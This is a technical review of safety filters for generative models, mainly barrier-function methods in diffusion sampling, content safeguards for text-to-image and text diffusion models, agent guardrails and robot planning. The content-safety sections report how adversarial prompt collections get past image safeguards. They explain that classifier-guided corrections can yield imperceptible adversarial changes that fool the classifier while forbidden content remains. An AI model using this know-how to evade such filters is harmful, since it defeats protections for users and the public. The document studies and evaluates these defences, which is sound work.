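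V(x) = min{h(x), max over all y of V(y)}

A solver that starts with V = h is finished immediately, because h(x) is never larger than the maximum of h. V therefore equals h whether the sample has two variables or 196,608. If only the finished output has to be in the allowed set, a draft outside it can still be moved inside as long as one step remains.

The barrier condition is also easy to check when the input has no limits, because the linear version of the condition can then fail only where the gradient is zero or several constraints conflict. Vertovec and colleagues limit the input, so they have to show that at every state in the set, some input within those limits satisfies the condition.

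What remains hard is staying close to the model, which V doesn't measure because it records only whether a correction exists.

Adding constraints makes it harder for a filter to stay close to the model's distribution. Suppose a plan has 384 waypoints, each independently clear of obstacles with probability 99%. Only 2.1% of the model's plans are clear at every waypoint, so the output of a filter that allows only clear plans must have a KL divergence from the model's distribution of at least ln(1/0.021), or 3.9. At 90% per waypoint, the share of clear plans falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the minimum divergence rises to 40. The minimum is lower for real plans because neighbouring waypoints tend to be clear or blocked together.

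### When looking ahead matters again

If an engineer caps the correction to protect quality, some drafts can no longer reach the allowed set. Suppose a draft is at distance 1 from the set, the model's own velocity is zero and each step lasts 0.01. A correction of size 2 is enough with 50 steps left, but with two steps left it has to be 50. Under a cap of 10, the draft can reach the set only if at least ten steps remain.

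In a real sampler, the model's velocity isn't zero and changes with every correction, so the exact value function V would have to account for the network's response to every possible draft. Even a constraint on one pixel involves the whole image, because the other pixels influence where the network moves that pixel. A slowly narrowing tube avoids computing V, but it requires a reliable lower bound on how fast the capped correction can raise h.

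Looking ahead also matters when the correction acts through only some of the variables. If a matrix B describes how the correction enters, the condition from the minimum-norm filter becomes

Δt·(∇h·Bu) ≥ s

When ∇h·B is zero, a correction cannot change h immediately, though it might raise h several steps later. This happens when a filter can change only a robot's planned actions but the constraint is on the resulting positions. Gadginmath and colleagues avoided the problem in their robot-arm test by constraining the actions themselves. They note that preventing collisions would require a model of how actions change the robot's state.

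V has far fewer variables in this case, because it has to cover the states of the robot and its surroundings, not every possible draft of the plan. A quadrotor has 13 state variables however long its plan is, so neural reachability may be practical. Cameras complicate this, so some robots use a learned, compressed description of what they see.

### What a barrier filter costs

Xiao and colleagues state that the computation needed to solve a general QP grows with the cube of the number of variables. A plan of 384 waypoints in two dimensions has 768 variables. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 times as many, so a general solver would need about 17 million times as much computation.

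This estimate ignores the structure of the problem. Just as the shortest correction for one constraint is a multiple of its gradient, the shortest correction for m constraints is a combination of their gradients:

u = λ₁·∇h₁ + … + λₘ·∇hₘ

The solver therefore only has to find m nonnegative numbers, one per constraint. With a single constraint, or with constraints on separate pixels, whose gradients don't overlap, each λ has the closed formula already described. The computation needed to apply it grows only linearly with the size of the sample.

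Constraints that share variables are harder. If 20 robots must keep apart, there are 190 pairs to check at each moment, and moving one robot away from another may push it toward a third. The solver must determine which constraints need a correction, and changing the λ for one constraint can change whether the others need one.

An engineer can reduce this cost by merging the constraints into one. Averaging them, as Gadginmath and colleagues did for smooth robot movements, gives a cheap formula but allows individual violations. A smooth version of the minimum is stricter:

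h(x) = −(1/β)·log(e^(−β·h₁(x)) + … + e^(−β·hₘ(x)))

This h is never larger than the smallest hᵢ, so keeping it at zero or above satisfies every constraint. But it can be lower than the smallest hᵢ by up to (ln m)/β. In the window test, with 3,500 pixels and a tolerance of 0.005, even a perfect match would fail unless β were above about 1,600. At such a large β, nearly all the gradient comes from the worst pixels, so each step may correct only a few pixels.

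Compressed codes reduce the number of variables, but the filter then has to work through the decoder. A 512 by 512 pixel Stable Diffusion image has 786,432 colour values, and its code has 16,384. To turn a constraint on the colour values into a correction to the code, the filter decodes the draft, calculates h and sends the gradient back through the decoder at each step.

One backward pass gives the gradient of only one number, so the filter would need 3,500 passes for 3,500 separate pixel constraints. One value in the code also affects many pixels, so constraints that are independent in the picture have overlapping gradients in the code, and the simple formula for separate pixels no longer works. Merging the constraints into a single h requires only one pass but has the drawbacks described above.

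Methods that learn the success probability π avoid the QP but need examples of success. Estimating the share ρ to within about 10% takes roughly 100 successes, which requires about 4,700 runs of the model if 2.1% of plans are clear and a million if ρ = 0.0001. Those runs estimate only ρ, whereas the sampler needs π and its gradient at every noisy draft it may visit.

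## Can these filters keep forbidden content out?

A barrier filter that keeps out violent or sexual pictures has to use a trained network's score as h, because no formula over pixels measures such content. The score can come from a classifier that recognises the forbidden content or from CLIP, which compares a picture with a text.

### A classifier as a barrier

Gadginmath and colleagues tried both kinds of score with their tightening tube. They report that the attempts failed on several occasions but give no failure rates. Sometimes the classifier confidently rated an unsafe picture as safe, so the filter did nothing.

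Suppose a classifier returns the probability p that a picture is forbidden, and the engineer sets h = 0.5 − p. If the classifier gives a forbidden picture p = 0.1, then h is 0.4 and the filter leaves the step unchanged. The safety theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the finished picture has h ≥ 0. Gadginmath and colleagues warn that their method enforces a stated constraint and can't replace the work of defining what is safe.

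The filter can fail in a second way even when the classifier correctly flags a picture. It looks for the smallest change that raises h, and that change may not remove the content. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, each between −1 and 1. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1 would change the classifier's log-odds by 0.001. Shifting every value by 0.013 in the direction that lowers the log-odds would then lower them by 10, enough to take p from 99.3% to 0.7%. On a screen with 256 brightness levels, each value would move by fewer than two levels, so the picture would look the same.

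Changes like this are called adversarial examples, and attackers find them by following a classifier's gradient, as the filter does. The model's later sampling steps offer some protection because they may remove a faint pattern as if it were noise, but no step comes after the last correction to remove a pattern it adds.

For this reason, a classifier can be less reliable for steering than for rejection. Suppose half of a model's pictures are forbidden and the classifier misses a tenth of those, with no false alarms. Out of 100 pictures, rejection keeps 50 harmless ones and five forbidden ones, so 9% of the accepted pictures are forbidden. Steering changes the 45 flagged pictures until they pass. If a fifth of those pictures pass but are still forbidden, 14 of the 100 finished pictures are forbidden. In this example, steering does better than rejection only if fewer than about 9% of the changed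 pictures are still forbidden. Every picture that either method outputs passes the classifier, so a fair test has to identify forbidden pictures some other way.

### A rule about the decoded picture

Gadginmath and colleagues also tested their filter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on compressed image codes. The rule they used was about pixels rather than meaning. The prompt was for a rustic bedroom, and the filter had to place a given picture of a window in the top right corner. A distinct region appeared there, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and blended into the wall.

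The paper attributes this to the model's decoder, which is not invertible. But the filter computed h on the decoded picture, so a blurred window means the filter didn't meet its condition. Either no latent code meets that condition, or the filter didn't find one.

A decoder can be non-invertible because many codes decode to the same picture or because some pictures have no code that produces them. The first makes the filter's task easier, since there are more solutions, and the second makes it harder. In Stable Diffusion, each position in the code has four values and corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A window of 50 by 70 pixels, as in the earlier experiment, has 10,500 colour values, but only about 220 code values lie directly beneath it. Neighbouring code values also affect the window, but there are still far too few to produce an arbitrary picture. The filter can meet the tolerance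 only if the decoder can produce something very close to the picture required in that window.

The filter also appears to have searched badly. Gadginmath and colleagues say they computed the gradient with a single backward pass through the decoder, but thousands of separate pixel constraints need more than one. The filter decoded the noisy drafts, although decoders are trained on the codes of clean pictures. The linear approximation may have added to the error.

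Encoding a picture that contains the window and decoding it again would help to separate the two explanations. A result within the tolerance would prove that a suitable code exists and that the filter missed it. The paper reports neither this check nor the final value of h, so it is unclear how much of the error each cause explains. Constraints can sometimes be met through a decoder. Zampini and colleagues met their target for the share of dark pixels in every picture this way, though one number per picture is a much looser constraint than thousands of exact colours.

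Gadginmath and colleagues suggest retraining the decoder or correcting the pixels after decoding. For forbidden content, the missing pictures are a smaller problem than the reliability of h, because a decoder can produce countless harmless pictures.

### Pushing away from unsafe concepts

Developers of content safeguards mostly push the sample away from unwanted content and count how often it still appears, without trying to prove invariance.

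Schramowski and colleagues published an early example, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), in 2023. SLD adds a third prediction to the two that classifier-free guidance compares. This prediction is based on a text that names unsafe concepts, and SLD uses it to push the sample away from them. SAFREE, published by Yoon and colleagues in 2025, works mainly by removing parts of the prompt's numerical representation that point toward unsafe concepts.

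The Safe Denoiser, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses examples of unsafe pictures instead of words. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, set out its mathematics. Suppose the training pictures divide into a safe set and an unsafe set, and let w be the chance that the current noisy draft came from an unsafe one. An ideal network predicts the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the draft:

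y = (1 − w)·y_safe + w·y_unsafe

Here y_safe and y_unsafe are the averages over each set. Solving for y_safe gives:

y_safe = y + [w/(1 − w)]·(y − y_unsafe)

The sampler therefore moves its prediction away from the unsafe average, and does so more strongly as w rises. The factor w/(1 − w) is 0.01 when w is 1%, 0.25 when w is 20% and 9 when w is 90%.

If the quantities were exact, this would be the same as conditioning on success, with 1 − w as the success probability π. A stochastic sampler would then produce the model's own distribution with the unsafe pictures removed. In practice, the method estimates y_unsafe from a limited collection of examples. It also can't compute the factor w/(1 − w), which would require comparing the draft with the entire safe training set at every step, so it uses a rough estimate multiplied by a constant that the engineer chooses. It applies the push only during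 an early part of sampling. With these changes, the equation no longer guarantees anything about the finished picture.

### Deciding when to push

All of these methods can push too weakly or too broadly, especially when the harmful and harmless parts of a prompt are hard to separate. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller (DSC) to an existing safeguard to adjust its push at each step. The controller measures how well a possible correction matches the evidence of unsafe content, and how much that correction overlaps with the direction that carries the rest of the prompt. It then chooses one of three actions:

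- apply the correction in full
- remove part of the correction that would also weaken the harmless content
- add nothing and leave the step to the original safeguard

The third action applies when the overlap is too large for either of the others. The controller therefore gives no extra help when harmful and harmless content overlap most. Its correction also fades over roughly the last quarter of sampling, but the tube theorem requires a filter to act until the end.

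The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three published collections of adversarial prompts, meant to get past safeguards: Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts), UnlearnDiff (116) and MMA-Diffusion (1,000). The table gives the attack success rate, the share of pictures that NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, classified as unsafe. SGF is Safety-Guided Flow, a successor to the Safe Denoiser. The last two columns, FID (lower is better) and CLIP score (higher is better), were measured using harmless captions.

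| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD with SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 | 30.36 |
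| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 | 30.36 |

SLD alone barely helped against the MMA-Diffusion prompts and noticeably reduced picture quality. The controller improved both safeguards on all three collections. On Ring-A-Bell, however, the difference between 5.1% and 2.5% is two pictures, assuming one picture per prompt. The MMA-Diffusion result is more certain because the 95% confidence interval for the improvement over SGF with SAFREE is 22 to 29 percentage points.

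The controller added 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.9 seconds per picture. All its parts seem to matter, since replacing any one of five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the MMA-Diffusion rate from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%. It also helped with other kinds of content. Over seven categories that included violence, self-harm and hate, the average probability of an inappropriate picture was 22.3% for the unmodified model, 15.3% with SAFREE and 8.8% with the controller added to SAFREE.

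### Asking a vision model during sampling

Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, come closest to using a classifier as a barrier. At each step, their sampler does the following:

1. It takes an ordinary denoising step and predicts the finished picture from the new draft.
2. It decodes the prediction and has a vision model compute the log-odds that the picture contains a forbidden concept.
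3. If the probability is 50% or less, it leaves the step unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it adds some fresh noise and moves the code in the direction that lowers the log-odds, with a strength that grows with the probability.

One version uses CLIP to compare the picture with 17 words related to nudity and with the names of 100 everyday categories, such as "apple" and "bed", and takes the difference between the two scores. The other version asks a vision-language model (a chatbot that can read images) a yes-or-no question about the picture and uses the relative probability that the model's next word is "yes" or "no". To forbid something else, the user only has to change the word list or the question.

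With h set to minus the log-odds, this method is a filter that does nothing when h is zero or more and pushes along the gradient of h when h is negative. Unlike a barrier filter, it doesn't calculate how large the push must be, so a picture can finish with h below zero.

Tan and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again using NudeNet to check the images. P4D is a fourth collection of adversarial prompts. The figures for the Safe Denoiser and SGF come from earlier papers, and the times for both methods are estimates.

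| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 93.4% | 74.7% | 67.6% | 95.2% | 20.50 | 4.01 |
| SAFREE | 40.4% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 59.0% | 23.51 | 5.32 |
| Safe Denoiser | – | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 | 4.04 |
| SGF | – | 5.1% | 16.4% | 29.7% | 23.73 | 4.06 |
| Steering with CLIP | 10.5% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 20.73 | 6.70 |
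| Steering with a vision-language model | 11.2% | 1.3% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 21.11 | 10.32 |

The vision-language model gave the lowest rates on every collection except P4D, where CLIP was slightly better, but sampling with it took two and a half times as long. Picture quality on harmless captions hardly changed. NudeNet wasn't used for steering, so these results can't come merely from exploiting errors in the steering network.

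One likely reason a classifier's gradient worked here but failed as a barrier is that the vision model here was given a prediction of the finished picture instead of a noisy draft. The comparison with everyday categories may also have made the CLIP score more reliable. Nobody has tested either explanation. The two groups also judged success differently, since a rate of 10% is good for a safeguard but would disprove a guarantee.

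The method did less well on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer flow model. With CLIP steering, attack success fell from 57–70% to 14–22%, but FID on harmless captions rose from 29.04 to 56.26. Tan and colleagues call this a slight degradation, although FID nearly doubled. The method should leave harmless pictures alone, so such a large change suggests that it often intervened when it shouldn't have. Tan and colleagues also noticed that steering sometimes leaves fine-grained texture in the pictures, as one would expect if part of the push changes the score used for steering rather than the content.

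In another test, the team suppressed the likenesses of ten celebrities, first one at a time and then up to nine at once. Other people's likenesses remained largely intact. But the evidence here is weaker because one version of CLIP steered the sampling and another judged the results, and the two may make the same mistakes.

### How far to trust the rates

The two studies report different attack success rates for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, 27.8% in one and 8.8% in the other, even though they use the same model, so comparing results across their tables is not very informative. The SGF row in the second table also seems to mix two set-ups. Its MMA-Diffusion rate of 29.7% matches the first table's result for SGF with SLD, but its other rates match SGF with SAFREE, which had an MMA-Diffusion rate of 42.3%.

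The measured rate of unsafe pictures also depends on the judge. For *Decoupled Safety Control*, five doctoral students rated all 1,000 MMA-Diffusion pictures from each method without knowing which method had made them. They rated 44.1% of the pictures from SLD with SGF unsafe, compared with 29.7% for NudeNet. For SAFREE with DSC, they rated 13.1% unsafe, compared with 16.7% for NudeNet and 7.2% for ShieldGemma 2, another automatic judge. DSC did better than SGF under every judge, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

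These collections are also limited to fixed prompts that other researchers published before the newest safeguards existed. An attacker who knows how a safeguard works could search for prompts that defeat it. The rates measured on known attacks may therefore be too low for new ones.

### Repairing part of a picture

Pushing the whole sample can change harmless parts of a picture. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) repairs only the offending region. At chosen steps, a network called the auditor checks the decoded draft for nudity and violence and marks the area with the highest risk. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, then generates five replacements for that area. The auditor scores them for safety, visual quality and fit with the prompt. If the best one is safer than the original and good enough in the other respects, the sampler blends it into the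 draft and continues. Otherwise, it keeps the draft unchanged.

This last rule ensures that an accepted repair never lowers the safety score, but the auditor itself assigns that score. On held-out pictures, the auditor agreed with 88% of the labels and missed 22% of the pictures labelled as nudity. The labels came from another vision-language model, so the auditor's accuracy could be different if people judged the pictures.

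Dhoot and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on several image models. These are some of the attack success rates they report:

| Model | Attack | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |

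On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the repairs stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks. On SDXL they stopped a quarter of the successful MMA-Diffusion attacks, although Dhoot and colleagues describe the remaining 3.92% success rate as near zero. On FLUX.1-dev they stopped only 15% of the successful SneakyPrompt attacks. Newer flow models sometimes override part of a repair and leave a blurred patch. The success rates before repair were far below the 95% or so that MMA-Diffusion reached in the other studies, so the benchmark must measure success differently, and its results can't be compared with theirs.

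Each step where the auditor triggers a repair adds seven to eight seconds on older models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the auditor's design could craft inputs that it scores as safe, so no repair would begin. The auditor also checks for only two kinds of harm, so it would miss a demeaning stereotype, for example.

### Stopping a picture early

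A sampler can also abandon a suspicious picture partway through. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt at each step, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the difference between the two runs to decide whether to stop. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, their method subtracts one set of internal activations from the other, summarises the differences in a few statistics and passes these to a linear classifier, which makes the decision. Each classifier learns from 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones, with no adversarial prompts among them.

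The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier stopped 5% of harmless requests. At that setting, it caught 92% to 96% of unsafe requests on average, depending on which of five image models it monitored. It beat six other detectors in 37 of 40 comparisons. Its lowest detection rate was 78%, for the MMA-Diffusion prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5. A stopped run took 61% to 72% less time than a complete one.

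The method's statistical guarantee limits false alarms but not missed unsafe requests. If future harmless requests resemble those used to set the threshold, the expected share that the classifier wrongly stops stays below a chosen level. On 1,600 harmless prompts chosen because they resemble unsafe ones, the classifier wrongly stopped 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on version 3.5, after training on 200 similar examples.

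Even a 5% false positive rate is high for a public service. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, the classifier blocks about 50 harmless requests for each unsafe one it catches.

How early a filter can act on meaning depends on what it takes as input. Dhoot and colleagues find that coherent shapes appear in decoded drafts only after 70% to 80% of sampling. In the predicted pictures that Tan and colleagues use, a celebrity's face is recognisable after 20%. Li, Wu and colleagues detected 88% of nudity requests and 85% of violence requests from the internal activations at step 5 alone, after 10% of sampling. A barrier that tightens early would therefore need to use predictions or activations, since a noisy draft contains little that a classifier can recognise.

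### Text written by diffusion

Most chatbots write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A text diffusion model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several rounds. In each round, it predicts probabilities for all the masked positions at once.

Yusuf and colleagues adapt the Safe Denoiser to these models. The user supplies unwanted texts, such as toxic passages or copyrighted documents. At each round, the method estimates how likely the current draft is to have come from each text, and averages the texts, weighted by those likelihoods. It then shifts the model's predicted probabilities away from that average. In their tests, the benefit levelled off at about 500 to 1,000 unwanted texts.

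The adaptation has a problem that doesn't arise with pictures. Gaussian noise can turn any picture into any draft, so each unsafe picture has some probability of being the source. Masking hides tokens but can't change them, so if a draft shows ten tokens and only nine match a reference text in the same positions, the exact probability that it came from that text is zero. With exact probabilities, the method would react only to drafts whose visible tokens all match a reference text.

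Yusuf and colleagues therefore replace the exact probability with a relaxed one that tolerates mismatches. This makes the method useful for text that is merely similar, but the result is no longer the quantity in the theorem. As in the image version, the engineer sets the strength of the push as a constant, and the push stops after a chosen round. They describe the method as steering text toward "*provably* safe regions", but the proof applies to an ideal version with exact probabilities and a complete division of the training data into safe and unsafe texts.

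Comparing texts position by position is also a crude measure of meaning. If a draft repeats a reference but begins one word later, almost none of the positions match, and a paraphrase may share no words with the original. The method is better suited to preventing a model from reciting particular documents, where the user wants to exclude the wording itself.

Yusuf and colleagues tested it on hazardous content, memorised training text and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. They report that it led to substantially fewer unsafe texts than existing methods did, while preserving quality and fluency.

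### Guardrails for language-model agents

When an agent uses a language model to take actions, harmless-looking text can lead to harm later. Suppose an agent manages an account with $100, and $80 of rent is due before any income arrives. An order for $50 headphones contains nothing that a content classifier would flag, and it leaves the balance positive. But the account will be overdrawn by $30 when the rent is due. This is the same situation as the car that is still 8 metres from the wall but needs 10 metres to stop.

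*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies reachability analysis to this problem. Its method learns a value function from the outcomes of simulated runs, which scores each action by the lowest future safety margin. In the example, ordering the headphones has a value of −30, and ordering a 15-dollar pair has a value of 5. A guardrail that uses these values can replace the first order with the second before any harm occurs.

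Ordinary guardrails mostly flag and block outputs, but refusing to act isn't always safe. An agent driving a car toward an obstacle, for example, has to brake or turn. In simulated driving and online shopping, the learned guardrail steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while they continued their tasks.

Like other learned value functions, this one can assign the wrong value to a state, so it offers no proof of safety. Training it also requires a simulator with a reliable signal of failure. A computer can easily detect a collision or an overdrawn account, but many conversations have no such signal. A simulator of conversations would also have to predict what the user does next.

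## Does a safe generated plan make a safe robot?

A barrier filter in denoising time can guarantee that every waypoint of a finished plan is clear of obstacles. It doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions when carrying out the plan, because the robot moves between the waypoints, follows the path with some error, and may share the space with moving people.

### Between the waypoints

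Suppose a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre is centred at the origin, and a plan has consecutive waypoints at (−1.1, 0.3) and (1.1, 0.3). If h is the squared distance from the centre minus 1, both waypoints have h = 0.3, so the filter leaves them unchanged. A robot that drives straight between them would hit the pillar, because its path passes 0.3 metres from the centre, where h = −0.91.

An engineer can prevent this by treating the pillar as larger than it is. If neighbouring waypoints are at most d apart and each is at least R from the pillar's centre, the straight line between them stays at least √(R² − d²/4) from the centre. To keep that line outside the pillar's true radius r, R must be at least √(r² + d²/4). In the example, d is 2.2 metres, so R must be at least 1.49 metres. With waypoints 10 centimetres apart, R has to exceed r by only about a millimetre. Collisions between waypoints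 are therefore a risk mainly in plans that contain jumps, such as those with local traps in the SafeDiffuser tests.

Tracking error needs a further margin. If a robot can stray 2 centimetres from its path, the engineer adds 2 centimetres. Moving obstacles need a much larger margin. If a robot follows each plan for half a second before replanning, a hand moving at 2 metres per second can travel a metre before the next plan, and a robot that kept a metre away from every hand could not work at a shared table.

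The robot must also be able to follow the plan, which it failed to do exactly in the Swimmer test by Zhang and colleagues.

### Correcting the plan during sampling

*CoBL-Diffusion* (Mizuta and Leung, 2024) keeps plans consistent with the robot's motion by generating only velocity commands. At each denoising step, the sampler uses the robot's equations of motion to compute the positions that result from the commands. It then checks a barrier condition that limits how fast the robot may approach the nearest pedestrian during execution. Where the plan breaks this condition, the sampler adjusts the command along the condition's gradient. It also adjusts commands using a control Lyapunov function, a score that is zero at the goal and that some command can lower everywhere else. Both adjustments have fixed strengths, so the method is a form of guidance and does not guarantee safety.

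The main test simulated a robot among eight recorded pedestrians, with 25 runs to each of eight goals. The robot had access to every pedestrian's future path. A run counted as a collision if the robot came within 0.7 metres of anyone. This is stricter than the distance people keep from each other, since 74.5% of the real pedestrians in the data came that close to someone. The last column gives the largest change in velocity between two moments, so lower values mean smoother movement.

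| Method | Runs with a collision | Final distance from goal (m) | Largest velocity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBL-Diffusion | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Without the goal term | 20.0% | 3.60 | 1.66 |
| With a distance term instead of the barrier | 42.5% | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| With discrete-time conditions | 48.0% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Diffuser, then a barrier filter | 29.0% | 7.94 | 1.74 |
| Straight line, then a barrier filter | 62.5% | 0.07 | 4.98 |
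| Velocity obstacles | 0% | 0.31 | 1.78 |

The Diffuser row compares correcting during sampling with correcting afterward on the same task. Correcting afterward caused 58 times as many collisions and left the robot almost 8 metres from its goal on average. But the two methods also differ in that CoBL-Diffusion has a goal term and its training penalised errors in the positions that its commands produced. The barrier filter in the comparison was also weak, since it failed in most runs when it corrected a straight line. A robot that can choose any velocity can always satisfy one barrier condition, so the filter probably failed because the conditions for several pedestrians conflicted or because it didn't allow for their motion.

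Velocity obstacles, a geometric method that rules out velocities that would lead to a collision, had no collisions and finished closer to the goal than CoBL-Diffusion. However, the diffusion planner moved more smoothly.

A real robot doesn't know where people will walk. Mizuta and Leung repeated the test with less of each person's eight-second path known, and assumed that people would then continue in a straight line at constant speed. Collisions occurred in 0.5% of runs when the first four seconds were known, 4% when two seconds were known, and 19.5% when only current positions and velocities were known. That is a large loss of safety, although Mizuta and Leung write that the assumption does not significantly compromise it. Replanning more often would help, but each plan took 4.8 seconds to generate.

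CoBL-Diffusion also needs the gradient of the robot's equations of motion. In *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026) plan for robots that can be simulated but whose equations of motion are unavailable. They stop denoising once the model has settled on a general route, then search for good commands by trial and error, penalizing those that break the barrier condition.

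### A second filter at execution

MA-SafeDiffuser, Ravish and colleagues' extension of SafeDiffuser to several robots, uses two filters. The first acts during denoising. By default, it constrains only the first waypoint, because the robots will soon replan, and relies on the model's smoothing to carry the safety margin to later waypoints. It can instead constrain all waypoints for a few denoising steps. The second filter acts just before the robots move. It limits the length of the proposed move and finds the nearest move that satisfies the barrier conditions.

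Ravish and colleagues tested two, four or eight simulated robots in a maze of 36 small rooms connected by doors. They counted a violation when a robot came too close to a wall, left the maze or crossed a wall between two time steps. The last check catches collisions like the one in the pillar example. The figures are averages over three runs of 700 steps.

| Robots | No filter | One filter for all robots | No filter, same runs as next column | Separate filter for each robot |
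|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 11.3 | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| 8 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 88.7 | 70.7 |

All robots reached their goals with and without the filters. The joint filter removed 54% to 73% of the violations and the separate filters removed 20% to 39%, although Ravish and colleagues give the overall range as 40% to 60%. Their theorem guarantees safety with probability 1 when every correction is feasible, yet some violations remained. They say that safe robots can pass within a few centimetres of a wall and register a "soft" violation. But the constraint requires a clearance of 0.11, and a soft violation begins below 0.09. Robots that met the constraint would therefore register no soft violations, unless the filter relaxed the constraint near doors.

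The violation count also leaves out collisions between robots, the hazard that distinguishes this problem from single-robot planning. The main tests used a hand-built denoiser instead of a trained network, and the study does not separate the effects of the two filters. With a small trained network and four robots, violations fell from 125 to 62.

### Braking along the planned path

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a method that leaves the sampler unchanged and adjusts only how fast the robot moves along the generated path. PACS is designed for policies that learn from human demonstrations. A barrier filter that pushes a robot arm away from a person can put the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, and the policy may be unable to continue from there. If the arm instead slows down or stops on its path, it stays in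 positions similar to those in the demonstrations.

The policy generates a short sequence of actions, such as 16 changes in joint angle. PACS computes the fastest motion through the resulting waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. A safety check then runs 1,000 times a second:

1. It takes the next short piece of the intended motion and adds a full stop along the same path.
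2. It computes every place the arm could occupy during this motion, allowing for tracking error.
3. It computes every place the person could reach in that time, given limits on their speed and acceleration, measurement error and sensor delay.
4. If the two regions don't overlap while the arm is moving, the arm carries out the next piece of the motion. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the previous check approved.

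If the arm starts safely, it therefore always has an approved way to stop. For example, an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.2 seconds and 10 centimetres to stop. A hand approaching at 2 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time, so the arm must begin braking by the time the hand is half a metre away.

This check is more cautious than the value function V, which would also account for swerving out of the way. But it needs no learned value function, and one check took 0.2 milliseconds. For tasks that require contact, such as taking an object from a hand, PACS allows the regions to overlap if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. The threshold is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move freely, 0.014 joules for a hand that could be clamped, and 0.001 joules for an eye.

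Römer and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm, with 30 trials per setting. "Unsafe time" is the share of time steps in which the arm broke the safety rule.

| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Unsafe time, no filter | Unsafe time, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
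| Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

SmolVLA is a flow-based policy that takes instructions in words. Every unfiltered trial broke the safety rule at some point, but this doesn't mean the arm hit someone every time, because the rule counts a moment as unsafe if a collision was possible while the arm had too much energy. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and the team then demonstrated the task with a real person.

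In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 43% of trials with a barrier filter and 80% with PACS. Recorded paths show that the barrier filter often pushed the arm away from the positions in the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble recovering. The comparison measures task success and does not include a violation rate for the barrier filter.

The gap was wider in three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table. Success averaged 4% with the barrier filter and 69% to 72% with PACS, depending on whether PACS allowed gentle contact. The same motion system succeeded 70% of the time without safety interventions, while a standard controller with no safety filter reached 91%, so converting the policy's commands into smooth joint motions lowered success more than the braking did. Römer and colleagues attribute most of this loss to inaccuracies in the conversion. PACS still depended on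 smooth motion through the whole sequence, since a version that handled one action at a time averaged only 41% to 44%.

Both studies found that a barrier filter applied after sampling moves the robot away from the plan its model generated, which may help explain why correcting afterward did so badly in the pedestrian test. CoBL-Diffusion avoids this by letting the model adjust the rest of the plan, and PACS avoids it by keeping the robot on the planned path. The studies used different robots and tasks, so they don't show which remedy is better.

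Braking can't get a robot past something that stays in its way. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work. Braking also depends on the sensors detecting every person within the assumed error. The policy must not use the robot's speed as an input, because slowing down would then put the policy in an unfamiliar situation.

RAIL, which Jung and colleagues published in 2024, also keeps a failsafe plan ready. According to Römer and colleagues, this plan is a stopping motion that stays as close as possible to the intended path, and RAIL uses reachability analysis to check that the motion is safe. They report that RAIL has handled only fixed obstacles so far and that it noticeably reduces task success.

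### Training the policy to avoid danger

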